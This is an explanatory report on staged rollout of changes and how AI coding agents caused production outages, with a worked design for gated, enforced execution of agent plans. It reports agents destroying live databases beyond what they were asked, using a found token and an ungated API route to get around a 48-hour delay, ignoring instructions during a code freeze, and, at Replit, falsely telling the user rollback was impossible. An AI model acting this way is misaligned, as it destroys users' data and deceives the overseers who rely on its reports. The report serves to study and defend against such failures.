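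The main addition is Snapstone, a system that bundles configuration changes into a package and releases it in stages. Each team decides which measurements show that its service is healthy, and Snapstone monitors them and rolls back the package if they get worse. Teams could stage configuration changes before, but setting this up took each team a lot of work, so few did it consistently. Snapstone can handle a data file like November's or a switch like December's.

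A file that changes every five minutes is hard to stage. If each version took an hour to reach every server, twelve versions would be spreading at once and the last servers would always have hour-old data. A check on each server may be more useful than a long rollout. Cloudflare now has its servers "fail stale", which means they reject a file they can't read and keep the last good one. If there isn't one, each product either lets traffic through ("fails open") or blocks it ("fails closed"). In November, failing stale would have left Cloudflare with slightly outdated bot detection instead of an outage.

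Cloudflare also began running separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. Each change to Workers, the service that runs customers' own programs, goes first to the copy used by free customers. The most critical groups get changes later and less often. This limits how many customers a faulty change can affect, but free customers bear more of the risk.

Finally, the company wrote a set of mandatory coding rules, the Codex. One rule forbids the shortcut that made the newer proxy crash in November instead of handling the error. An AI reviewer flags possible violations for extra review by people. Cloudflare says that if it had enforced these rules earlier, reviewers would have rejected the code behind both outages. That's plausible for November, but the December bug was many years old, so a reviewer that looked only at new code in 2025 would have missed it.

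The evidence that the programme worked is thin. Cloudflare reports that its staged process for Workers ran more than 50 times in one week, and that over 200 staff took part in an emergency drill on 7 April. These figures measure use of the new procedures, not how many bad changes they stop. The company has published no comparison of outages before and after. A few months without a major outage would prove little, since Cloudflare called the November outage its worst since 2019. It would be more informative to know how many configuration changes Snapstone has rolled back, along with the number of false alarms.

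The change is also incomplete by design. Configuration now goes out in stages "in most cases", which leaves some that doesn't.

### When is a change too urgent for stages?

Pressure to skip stages grew in 2026 as AI tools found more security flaws. Microsoft fixed over 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). In the same article, Yuval Itzchakov, technology chief at a security company, said that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, "often without the full testing cycle". These patches can change parts that the rest of the system depends on.

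It's less clear how many of that month's outages came from patching. The best-supported case is the US National Security Agency, where an internal network went down on 17 November. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed patches to PHP, a programming language used on many websites, after which some systems did not restart properly. The agency itself called the work scheduled routine maintenance. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug for its problems, Apple blamed an internal update, and Microsoft's large outage came from a fix it had begun deploying over the summer. The FCA's records, which may omit failed emergency repairs, don't establish whether rushed changes fail more often.

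Few flaws turn out to need an emergency patch. Of 100,000 that researchers disclosed in 2026, 1,363 (1.4%) were known to have been exploited. The true number is probably higher, and nobody can be sure in advance which flaws attackers will choose. Still, a company that treats every flaw as an emergency risks a rushed change many times more often than it needs to.

The choice depends on how much damage attackers do during the wait. Suppose a security company protects 100,000 websites and has a new blocking rule ready. All the following numbers are invented:

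- One rule in 500 is faulty and would take down every site that has it. A global outage would cost $10 million.
- Each break-in that the rule would have prevented costs $20,000.
- The company can try the rule on 1% of sites first. A five-minute trial catches 80% of faulty rules and a 30-minute trial catches 90%.

Immediate release has an expected outage cost of $20,000 ($10 million / 500). A five-minute trial reduces that to $4,000, and a 30-minute trial to $2,000, but break-ins continue during the trial. The table adds the costs of outages and break-ins, ignoring the small effects on the 1% of sites in the trial.

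| Break-ins per hour without the rule | Release at once | 5-minute trial | 30-minute trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $20,000 | $4,200 | **$3,000** |
| 6 | $20,000 | **$14,000** | $62,000 |
| 60 | **$20,000** | $104,000 | $602,000 |

Releasing a rule to every server at once is the best choice only if the rule would prevent more than about ten break-ins an hour. Below that rate, even a short trial is worth the delay. A rule that only gathers information, like CrowdStrike's file, prevents few break-ins directly, so it belongs near the top of the table.

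The result also depends on how well the company has tested the rule. If engineers skip the tests to save time and one rule in 50 is faulty, immediate release costs $200,000 and the five-minute trial costs $140,000, so the trial is better even at 60 break-ins an hour. Teams that cut testing in an emergency therefore have more reason to keep a short canary, as AWS does when it shortens the waits for urgent fixes without removing any steps.

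Five minutes would have been long enough to detect Cloudflare's fault in December but not the one in Firebase, so a team has to know how quickly its own alarms respond. It also has to decide whose losses to count. When CrowdStrike's file crashed computers in hospitals, much of the harm fell on people who had no say in how the company released its updates.

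## What has gone wrong when AI agents made the changes?

In the best-documented cases, an AI agent deleted part of a live system that nobody had asked it to delete. There was usually some kind of gate, but the agent ignored it or took a route the gate didn't cover. Most of the data was recovered, sometimes only because a hosting company had copies its customer couldn't see. It's much harder to establish whether agents' changes fail more often than people's.

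### The Cost Explorer outage

For 13 hours in mid-December 2025, AWS customers in parts of mainland China could not use Cost Explorer, a service that shows their spending. Two months later, Rosner-Uddin (2026) reported in the Financial Times article *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* that engineers had let Kiro, an Amazon coding agent that can run commands as well as write code, change the system. According to four people familiar with the matter, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

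Two approval steps could have stopped this. By default, Kiro asks its user for permission before taking any action, and AWS normally requires a second person to approve such a change. But AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of their users, so Kiro had the engineer's permissions. The engineer was using a *role*, a named set of permissions, that allowed more than Amazon expected. Kiro's commands were therefore treated as valid requests from an authorized user, and no software held them until a colleague approved.

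Amazon published a rebuttal the day after the report. It blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and argued that the same role could have caused the same problem with any tool or with manual work. It also said the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries.

On this account, the approval controls had a gap. That explanation is correct but incomplete. A role that required a second approval would have delayed the deletion no matter who or what proposed it. But an overly broad role does harm only when it is misused, and few engineers would repair a live service by deleting its environment.

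Amazon also called the involvement of AI a "coincidence", which is hard to reconcile with what Eric Brandwine, one of its security executives, later told The Register. He described agents that, when asked to upgrade a database, became fixated on deleting and recreating it, although no attacker had interfered. He wasn't necessarily talking about Kiro, but the behaviour is the same. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) summarises the interview.

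Amazon employees blamed the decision to run the agent unsupervised. One senior employee told Rosner-Uddin that engineers had let an agent "resolve an issue without intervention" and that the resulting outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". If they are right, narrowing the agent's permissions is only part of the remedy, because an agent can also do damage within the permissions it is supposed to have.

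It is unclear from either account whether Kiro asked before it deleted anything. If the engineer had switched off requests for approval, nobody saw the plan, which would call for an approval step that users can't switch off. If Kiro did ask, somebody saw and approved the plan, which would call for a clearer warning or a better reviewer.

Amazon responded with staff training and mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack, a technology news site, noted that the company didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers agents' access. By June 2026, according to Brandwine, every agent at Amazon had its own identity, so the logs record when an agent acted on an engineer's behalf. A separate identity also lets Amazon give an agent fewer permissions than the engineer has.

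The number of such outages is also disputed. Employees described an earlier one involving Amazon Q Developer, an older coding assistant. Amazon first told the Financial Times that "both instances" were user error and that the earlier one hadn't affected a customer-facing AWS service. In its rebuttal, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The two statements are compatible if the earlier outage affected only an internal system outside AWS.

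### Amazon's reported sign-off rule

In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). In one of them, customers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts for nearly six hours. Amazon's retail technology teams discussed the problems at their weekly meeting on 10 March.

The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted a briefing note for that meeting. The note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one factor. In it, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. The newspaper saw two versions of the note and reported that the reference to AI-assisted changes was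 removed before the meeting.

Amazon disputed most of this. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that AWS wasn't affected. It also called reports of new approval requirements "false". In *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026), the company said that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. It added that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims. The note and the denial could both be accurate if Treadwell's rule was a proposal that Amazon dropped, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it was.

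In the one incident that Amazon connects to AI, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The reported rule might not have covered this, because a person made the change and the AI only gave advice. Even if it did, a senior engineer would have caught the mistake only by knowing that the wiki was out of date. Experienced staff are more likely to know such things, which is the best argument for the rule. However, Amazon concluded that its systems let one team's error spread too far, and a smaller first stage of the rollout would address that more directly.

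The rule would also create a lot of work. Suppose a senior engineer oversees five juniors who each make four AI-assisted changes a day. At 15 minutes per review, sign-off would take five hours a day, and the obvious way to cope is to read less carefully.

Brandwine expects this to happen. People who repeatedly approve agents' actions will do a good job at first, he said, then "an okay job", and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compares them to hospital staff who stop responding to alarms after too many false ones. This is an analogy, not a measurement of approvals at Amazon. Hembree also notes that Amazon sells services for running agents and profits if customers drop human checkpoints. The argument is weaker against the peer review that Amazon introduced after the Cost Explorer outage if reviewers only occasionally decide whether to grant access to production, rather than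 approve each action.

No later results of the sign-off rule appear to be public, and Amazon is unlikely to publish any while it denies that the rule exists.

### Replit: an instruction in place of a gate

Replit's AI agent builds software from customers' descriptions. In July 2025, it deleted the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's production database during a *code freeze*, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. Lemkin had told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist (2025).

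This was a plan-then-apply workflow in which the agent was instructed to show Lemkin its plan before applying it. Nothing enforced that instruction, because the agent could reach the live database whether or not it had shown him anything.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, but in posts that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin reported that the rollback worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still recover. An executor's report on its own failure is poor evidence of the damage, so someone should check the system directly.

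Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". Fortune (2025) reported that the company began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system, and started work on a "planning-only" mode in which the agent can't change live code. The separation is the strongest of these changes because it works even if the agent ignores every instruction.

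### A Terraform destroy command on live systems

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers online courses in data engineering. Writing as alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, he gave an unusually complete account of how he lost its infrastructure in February 2026. He was moving another website to AWS with the help of Anthropic's Claude Code. The agent advised keeping the two projects separate, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. After that:

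1. Grigorev had a new computer and had left Terraform's record of existing infrastructure on the old one. He let the agent run both the plan and the apply. With no record, Terraform started building everything again.
2. He noticed the long list of new objects and stopped the apply, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.
3. He asked the agent to find and delete only the duplicates, using AWS's own commands.
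4. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of objects. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current record with the old one, which listed the live course platform. He didn't notice.
5. The agent announced that it would use `terraform destroy` instead, because this would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev thought that sounded logical and let it continue.
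6. Terraform destroyed everything in the record, including the database with two and a half years of students' work. The automatic backups went too.

Terraform normally lists what it is about to destroy and waits for a person to type "yes". This command ran with automatic approval, which skips that confirmation. Grigorev still provided some check, since he read the agent's message and could have stopped the command. But the message explained the method without listing what would be destroyed. A list that included the course database would have given him a much better chance of noticing the mistake.

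The agent's reasoning was sound for Terraform's record as it stood a few minutes earlier, when it contained only the duplicates. Grigorev had approved the action, but the record changed before the agent carried it out, so the same command had a quite different effect. A stale plan can do harm in much the same way, even when the reviewer was right to approve it.

AWS found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see in his own account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows. He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. Instead, he reads every plan and runs the commands himself. He also turned on deletion protection in Terraform and AWS, and keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, a program restores the latest backup to a new database and checks that it can read the data.

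### A slow route and a fast one at Railway

On 24 April 2026, an agent took nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms. The company's founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was working in a test environment when some credentials didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a *volume*, the storage that holds a database, at the hosting company Railway.

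The agent had no permission of its own to do that. It searched for a token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete volumes. The agent assumed the volume belonged only to the test environment and didn't check.

Railway did give anyone who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo it. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company's programming interface had no such delay because automated scripts relied on it to act at once. The agent used that interface, which resembles the fast routes that let configuration changes skip a staged rollout, except that here the agent picked the route.

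Written rules failed here as they had at Replit. The agent's instructions forbade destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When asked afterwards to explain itself, the agent listed the rules it had broken. That list is text generated by a model and may not describe what caused the deletion, although Crane calls it a confession. His conclusion doesn't depend on it. He argues that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing", so the systems that receive the commands have to do the enforcing.

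Crane and Railway disagree about whether tokens could be restricted. Crane wrote that every token had full power. According to Abdelwahab, narrower tokens existed, including one limited to a single project or environment, but Railway's steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. By either account, a customer who followed the easiest path got a token that was far too powerful.

When Crane wrote his account, Railway still could not tell him, after more than 30 hours, whether it could recover the data. PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup, and its customers were rebuilding bookings from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered all the data. It keeps disaster backups off site, and now applies the 48-hour delay to its API as well.

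| Case | Gate | Did the agent meet it? | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Instruction to show changes first | Yes, and ignored it | Full, by rollback |
| Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Second person's approval | No, the engineer's role let it skip this | Service back after 13 hours |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Terraform's confirmation question | No, automatic approval was on | Full, after about 24 hours |
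| PocketOS, April 2026 | 48-hour delay on Railway's website | No, it used another route | Full, after more than 30 hours |

Recovery isn't always possible. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season, so the show couldn't air.

The people involved often had little idea what the agent was about to delete, and the agent was also wrong about the state of the system. AWS researchers have described how an agent's assumptions about the system diverge from the facts when it reasons for a long time without checking, and how it then issues commands based on those assumptions. The longer it reasons, the larger the error becomes, according to Fortune (2026). Terraform, by contrast, refreshes its record of the system before it computes a plan. An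 agent needs to do the same, or to use a tool that forces it to check the system again before any deletion.

Brandwine found that instructions explaining why an action would cause an outage steered agents towards safer alternatives far more often than instructions that only forbade it. He gave no figures, and even with a large improvement, agents would still attempt some deletions that an enforced gate would have to block.

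A gate of that kind may have worked in May 2026, when a Railway customer asked the company's own agent why a database had crashed. In the forum post *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, danniel-porto (2026) reported that the agent had erased all the data. Railway's agent needs the user's approval for destructive actions. An automated reply pointed out that the screenshots showed both the deletion and the replacement as "Discarded", which would mean the data was untouched. The customer never confirmed this, and the case is public only because they thought the gate had failed.

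### Do agents' changes fail more often?

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, collects 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. The collection is a useful source of examples, but like most outage studies, it doesn't count the changes that went well.

A survey by Undo, which sells debugging tools, has the same problem, though less obviously. The survey covered 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies in July and August 2026. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% of them said their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months.

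The survey's 81% figure is a share of companies, not of changes. If a company makes *n* AI-assisted changes and each has a probability *p* of causing an incident, the chance of at least one incident is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A company that makes 1,000 changes in six months has an 81% chance of at least one incident if one change in 600 causes one. The UK financial firms that the FCA studied had incidents from 1.6% of all their changes in 2019, before these tools existed. At that rate, a firm would have an 81% chance of an incident after about 100 changes. The survey result is therefore compatible with AI-assisted changes being either much safer or much more dangerous than ordinary ones.

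Some of Undo's other results are more informative. The leaders estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before engineers fully understand it, which suggests peer review is already weakening. And 93% said that a false statement by an AI had led their teams to the wrong cause of a problem, so the tools can slow repairs as well as cause faults. These are managers' impressions, collected by a company that benefits if debugging looks difficult.

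DORA found in 2025 that AI tools increase delivery but often reduce stability. This is better evidence because it relates AI use to results, but it has the same weaknesses as DORA's surveys on approval boards.

The rapid growth in agents' work makes raw counts especially misleading. In early 2026, Alphabet's finance chief told investors that agents wrote about half of the company's code, The Stack reported. Amazon had set a target for 80% of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, according to some of its employees. Suppose a company's agents improve while it gives them ten times as much to do:

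| | First month | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Changes by agents | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Share that cause an incident | 2% | 0.5% |
| Incidents | 20 | 50 |

The number of incidents more than doubles, even though each change is only a quarter as likely to cause one. Customers would have good reason to mind the extra 30 incidents, but the increase would not mean that the company's agents had become less reliable.

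The share of incidents that involve AI is no better a measure. If agents write half of a company's code and their code is exactly as good as the rest, AI will be involved in about half of the incidents that faulty code causes.

People also disagree about which incidents to count. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public list of harm from AI. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an AI-generated entry in that list, attributes outages at both Amazon's shop and AWS to inadequate review of AI-generated code. Amazon says that no AI-written code was involved in the shop's outages and that AWS wasn't affected. Researchers could also reasonably disagree about whether to count an incident in which an engineer followed a chatbot's bad advice.

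A fair test would compare the change fail rates of agents and people on similar changes that go through the same gates. The changes have to be similar because a company may give its agents easy work, such as updating text, and keep risky database changes for its senior staff. Amazon could probably run this test from its own logs, which now separate what an agent did from what an engineer did. The company has said it has "not seen compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools". When The Register followed this up in March 2026 (*Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*), Amazon stood by the statement but supplied no data that would let others check it.

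## What would staged execution of an AI-generated plan look like?

Staged execution of an AI agent's plan would look much like a cautious software release. A separate program would carry out the plan in batches, with permission to do only what people had approved, and would stop whenever a check failed. The example below is invented, but operators already use most of its parts.

An online shop has 400,000 customer accounts. Some customers have two, usually because they forgot the first and registered again. The shop asks an AI agent to merge the duplicates, and the agent finds 12,000. It proposes to move each duplicate's orders and loyalty points into the customer's main account and then delete the duplicate.

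| Step | Practice it borrows | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| List of intended actions | Plan-then-apply | Harmful actions behind a sensible goal |
| Automated rules | Policy checks on plans | Forbidden actions, or far too many |
| Human approval | Peer review | Wrong goal or bad matching |
| Restricted executor | Separate permissions | Actions outside the plan |
| Fresh check of each account | Conditional writes | Stale plans |
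| First batch of 40 | Canary release | Faults that affect many accounts |
| One-day wait | Soak time | Harm that takes hours to appear |
| Batches of 400, 2,000 and 9,560 | Staged rollout | Faults in rarer kinds of account |
| At most 500 deletions an hour | Rate limits | Damage that outruns the engineers |
| 30 days before permanent deletion | Delayed deletion | Harm that customers notice late |

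### From proposal to approval

The agent submits 12,000 entries like this one:

```
merge account 118204 into account 90377
  matched on:  name, phone number, payment card
  orders:      move 3
  points:      120 + 450 -> 570
  118204:      hide now, delete after 30 days
  to undo:     restore both accounts from saved copies
  only if:     neither has changed since Monday 09:14
```

Each entry includes the way to undo the merge, so a reviewer can judge that too. *POLAR* (2026) criticises earlier agent systems for letting people audit rollback steps only after execution.

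Software then checks the list against the shop's rules. Every merge needs at least two matching details, no duplicate may appear twice, and the plan may not delete more than 5% of all accounts. The agent's 12,000 deletions are 3% of the total, so the plan passes. The check might reject a plan based on a faulty search that matched everyone called Smith.

The research system Cordon uses a similar limit (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026). It sits between an agent and its tools, keeping file changes in a private copy and outgoing messages in a queue until it has checked the whole task. In one test, an agent ran a clean-up command inside a folder it had permission to edit. Cordon counted the files the command would delete, found more than the policy allowed, and discarded the deletions.

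Cordon stopped all 45 risky tasks in the main test before they did harm, while stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14. But the researchers built those tasks by combining nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of multi-step risk, which Cordon is designed to catch. The result shows that the design works as intended, but it doesn't measure how many ordinary mistakes Cordon would stop. Cordon also can't check a tool whose effects it can't observe.

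The shop needs several rules because a plan can pass one check and fail another. Benchmarks of AI-written infrastructure code, the kind that Terraform reads, show this. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) tested seven models on 17 tasks. It checked whether the code was valid, whether Terraform could plan it and whether it passed two security scanners, and found that none of these results reliably predicted the others. Zhang, Pan and colleagues argued in *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) that earlier benchmarks relied too much on correct syntax, so their 153 tasks also test whether the code deploys, does what the user wanted and is secure.

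Older scores are a poor guide to current models. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026) reports that GPT-4 solved 86.6% of a set of Python tasks but only 19.36% of the Terraform tasks in a 2024 benchmark. Far stronger models have since replaced GPT-4. These benchmarks also test models on creating new infrastructure from a written description, so they don't measure how well a model avoids damaging existing data.

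Next, a person reviews the plan. At 20 seconds per entry, reading all of it would take 67 hours, so she reads the matching rule, the totals and a random sample of 100 entries. If 3% of the merges are wrong, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 0.1% are wrong, the chance is about 10%, and 12 customers could still lose an account to someone else.

Some researchers would let software decide when a person needs to look. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) gives each repair that an agent proposes a score:

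*RC* = 1 − (*B* / *B*<sub>max</sub>) × (1 − *r*)

Here *B* is the repair's blast radius in a simulation, *B*<sub>max</sub> is the largest blast radius among the repairs under consideration, and *r* is how easily the repair can be undone. The researchers set *r* using 30 recoveries they had labelled by hand, giving 0.90 to a configuration rollback and 0.10 to a restart. A repair that scores above a threshold goes ahead, and a person reviews the rest.

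The formula makes a moderate repair look safer when the agent also suggests a drastic one. Redirecting traffic has an *r* of 0.30. If its blast radius is 20 and it is the only candidate, it scores 0.30. If the agent also suggests an action with a blast radius of 100, that score rises to 0.86, although redirecting traffic is as dangerous as before. A fixed limit, like the shop's 5%, doesn't have this problem.

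### Enforcing permissions outside the agent

The reviewer's approval of the list does not by itself keep the agent to it. If the agent has full access to the customer database, it can delete any account, whether or not it is on the list. Replit's agent similarly deleted a live database despite its instructions.

The shop therefore gives the agent read-only access. The executor is an ordinary program with no language model in it, and only the executor can merge accounts. The database enforces the terms of the approval:

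- The executor can merge and hide only the accounts on the approved list.
- It can hide at most 500 accounts an hour.
- It can't delete anything permanently.
- Its permission expires after two weeks.

The approval includes a fingerprint of the list, a short code that changes if any entry changes. If the agent revises the list after approval, the fingerprint no longer matches and the database rejects the work. The reviewer's approval therefore limits what can happen to the accounts, even if the agent misunderstood its task or described it badly.

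Research systems use the same separation. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) treats the agent as an untrusted component that could attempt anything. *Progent* (2025) checks every tool call against a list of rules and blocks any that no rule allows. But a language model can propose new rules as the task develops, so a mistake by that model could still allow too much. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), the data's owner sets the upper limit, and the agent's builder can only tighten it.

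Commercial products are less consistent. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that 5 of 14 policy mechanisms in production depended on the model following written instructions. Some of these products also have stronger controls in the operating system, but ordinary users mostly write their rules as instructions.

*ARBITER* (Habibi and Leon-Garcia, 2026) applies the separation to Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines. A model chooses among four actions, such as adding one copy of a program or returning to an earlier version. Ordinary software checks the size of the action, then checks the current state of the system just before executing the action.

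The researchers ran 78 recorded model answers through these checks. The software allowed 77 and blocked one, which would have added three extra copies when the limit was one. It also rejected all 11 deliberately bad inputs, including a command to delete a whole section of the system. In a live test, Anthropic's Sonnet model picked the right service to repair in all five runs.

These results show that the limits hold, but not that people would approve the right repairs, because the test software automatically approved every valid plan. The live tests also used only four machines, and ARBITER can automatically reverse only two of its four actions.

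### The first 40 accounts

The reviewer approves the list on Monday and the executor starts on Tuesday. Just before each merge, it reads both accounts again and locks them until it has finished. If either has changed since the agent read it, the executor skips the pair and takes the next one. One customer placed an order overnight, so the executor does not merge her accounts.

Other agents can also make a plan stale. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents working on one virtual machine. One is trying to destroy it permanently, and the other is trying to destroy and recreate it. If both keep retrying after errors, the outcome depends on timing. The paper's system, CloudWeaver, checks each operation against a shared record before sending it to the cloud, and tells a blocked agent what the other is trying to do.

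In a test with six operations on Microsoft's cloud, starting each operation as soon as possible took 18 seconds, but one operation failed. Running them one at a time took 33 seconds. CloudWeaver completed all six in under 26 seconds. The test shows that the method can work, but it was too small to show how well it would work with thousands of operations.

The shop's first fault now appears in the program that merges accounts, which keeps the larger of the two points balances instead of adding them. Account 90377 should have 570 points but would end up with 450. The executor compares each result with the plan before saving it and finds that 31 of the 40 results don't match. It discards the whole batch, so no customer loses any points.

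EffectMatch, a system from the Harbin Institute of Technology, makes this comparison for agents that change databases. It holds the changes in a *transaction*, a group of changes that the database saves or discards together. It then lists every change, including side effects that the agent's command didn't mention, and saves the result only if it matches what people approved.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested EffectMatch on three database tasks in which hidden automatic rules altered the result of an acceptable command. EffectMatch stopped all 27 faulty runs, while a check that looked only at the commands let them all through. On 12 business tasks, EffectMatch rejected all 117 wrong results and accepted all 36 runs without an injected fault. It typically added about a millisecond on local business tasks.

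The main difficulty is that somebody has to specify the right result in advance. A larger test of 206 tasks used saved results from correct runs, which a company wouldn't have for a new task. If an outside service can't hold a change for inspection, EffectMatch may detect a mismatch only after the damage is done. It can then stop later steps, but it can't undo the change.

### A fault that affects one account in 200

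Engineers fix the merge program, the executor repeats the first batch, and all 40 results match the plan. It then waits a day.

The second fault is in the plan itself. Some business customers approve purchases for their colleagues, and a separate program sends the requests to the approver's account number. The agent didn't know about this program. If the executor hides an approver's old account, the requests still go there, but nobody sees them and the colleagues' orders never ship. Comparing the result with the plan can't reveal the fault, because the executor did exactly what the plan specified.

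If one duplicate in 200 belongs to an approver, the chance that a random batch of 40 contains at least one such duplicate is 1 − (1 − 1/200)<sup>40</sup>, or about 18%. The table gives the chance for other batch sizes and frequencies.

| Batch size | One in 200 | One in 1,000 | One in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 18% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 400 | 87% | 33% | 4% |
| 2,000 | Over 99.9% | 86% | 18% |

By chance, the first batch contains no approvers, so no problems appear that day. The batch of 400 contains two. Two stuck customers are probably too few to show up in a statistical comparison, but the team has also set an alarm for any message sent to a hidden account, since no such message should ever be sent. The alarm goes off that afternoon and the executor stops.

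The team could have done better by listing every setting in the customer database and choosing the first 40 accounts to include at least one with each. This would have raised the chance of including an approver from 18% to 100%. The method works only for settings the team can list, and 40 accounts would still miss many rare combinations of settings.

The team also has to decide in advance who can stop and restart the work. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which concerns agents that modify themselves, recommends that every trial have an explicit stop condition and someone with the authority to stop it. At the shop, the executor can stop by itself, but only a person can restart it. The agent revises the remaining entries so that each merge also updates the approver's account number. The revised list needs a new approval.

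### Undoing a merge

The two approvers need their old accounts back. One has placed an order since the merge, and just restoring the saved copies would erase that order. The executor has to restore the old account and keep the new order. The other 438 merges stay in place.

Undoing a task is harder if it touches several systems. A database can undo its own changes, but an agent may also have edited files and called outside services. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) treats coordinating undo across these systems as an open problem, especially when several agents work at once and one agent's work must be undone without undoing another's.

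Restarting after a crash can do damage too. If the executor stops just after adding 120 points and then repeats the merge, the customer gets the points twice. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a retry is safe only if the first attempt didn't happen, repeating it has no further effect, or the system can recognise the duplicate. The shop therefore gives each merge a number that the database accepts only once.

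The clearest evidence that being able to undo changes helps agents comes from *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which repairs failing cloud services. STRATUS limits each repair attempt to 20 commands and tells the agent to try commands in a dry run where possible. It records the state of the cloud system before an attempt and scores the system's health before and after by counting alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines. If the score gets worse, STRATUS reverses the commands, starting with the last. It rejects commands that it can't reverse or replaces them, for example by moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it.

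| Version of STRATUS, using GPT-4o | Problems solved, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 |
| Several attempts, without undo | 3 |
| Several attempts, with undo | 9 |

Undo made a large difference because a failed repair often left the system in a worse state for the next attempt. However, thirteen problems is a small sample, and GPT-4o is an old model. On a second benchmark, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems, but in eight problems it took advantage of simulated faults that disappeared after a restart, whereas many real faults would persist.

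STRATUS's safety guarantee also depends on perfect undo, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge is hard to achieve, and on only one agent making changes at a time. The health score includes only certain kinds of problems, so STRATUS would have accepted the bug in the shop's points balances, which would have caused no alerts.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Mechanisms for undoing effects outside the agent, such as payments or deletions, were even rarer.

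### Larger batches and permanent deletion

After the new approval, the executor merges 2,000 accounts in four hours, waits another day, and merges the remaining 9,560 in about 19 hours. The hourly limit sets this pace. If a new fault appears in the last batch and engineers take an hour to respond, the fault can affect at most 500 customers instead of nearly 10,000. The database counts the merges, because a faulty executor might also miscount them.

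The duplicate accounts stay hidden for 30 days before they are deleted, so a customer who returns from holiday to find someone else's orders in her account can still get her old account back. The delay has to apply to every way of deleting an account. Railway's delay failed to protect PocketOS because it didn't cover every method of deletion.

On day 30, a different program checks each account again and deletes it only if the account is still hidden, nothing has tried to use it, and the customer has no open complaint. This check will still miss some mistakes, because someone who shops only before Christmas may not discover a bad merge for eleven months. The shop could keep the hidden accounts for a year, but it would then be storing personal data long after it had any other use for the data.

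## Where does software change management fail as a model for AI-generated plans?

Software change management is least useful as a model when an AI agent behaves differently because of the checks. The usual checks depend on nobody having designed the change to get past them, and on the first few servers reacting to it as the rest will. They also work best when a company has thousands of similar servers, and reviewers who can keep up with the changes and don't all make the same mistakes. AI-generated plans can break any of these conditions, though engineers can usually fix the problem at least partly.

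### Authors who aim for approval

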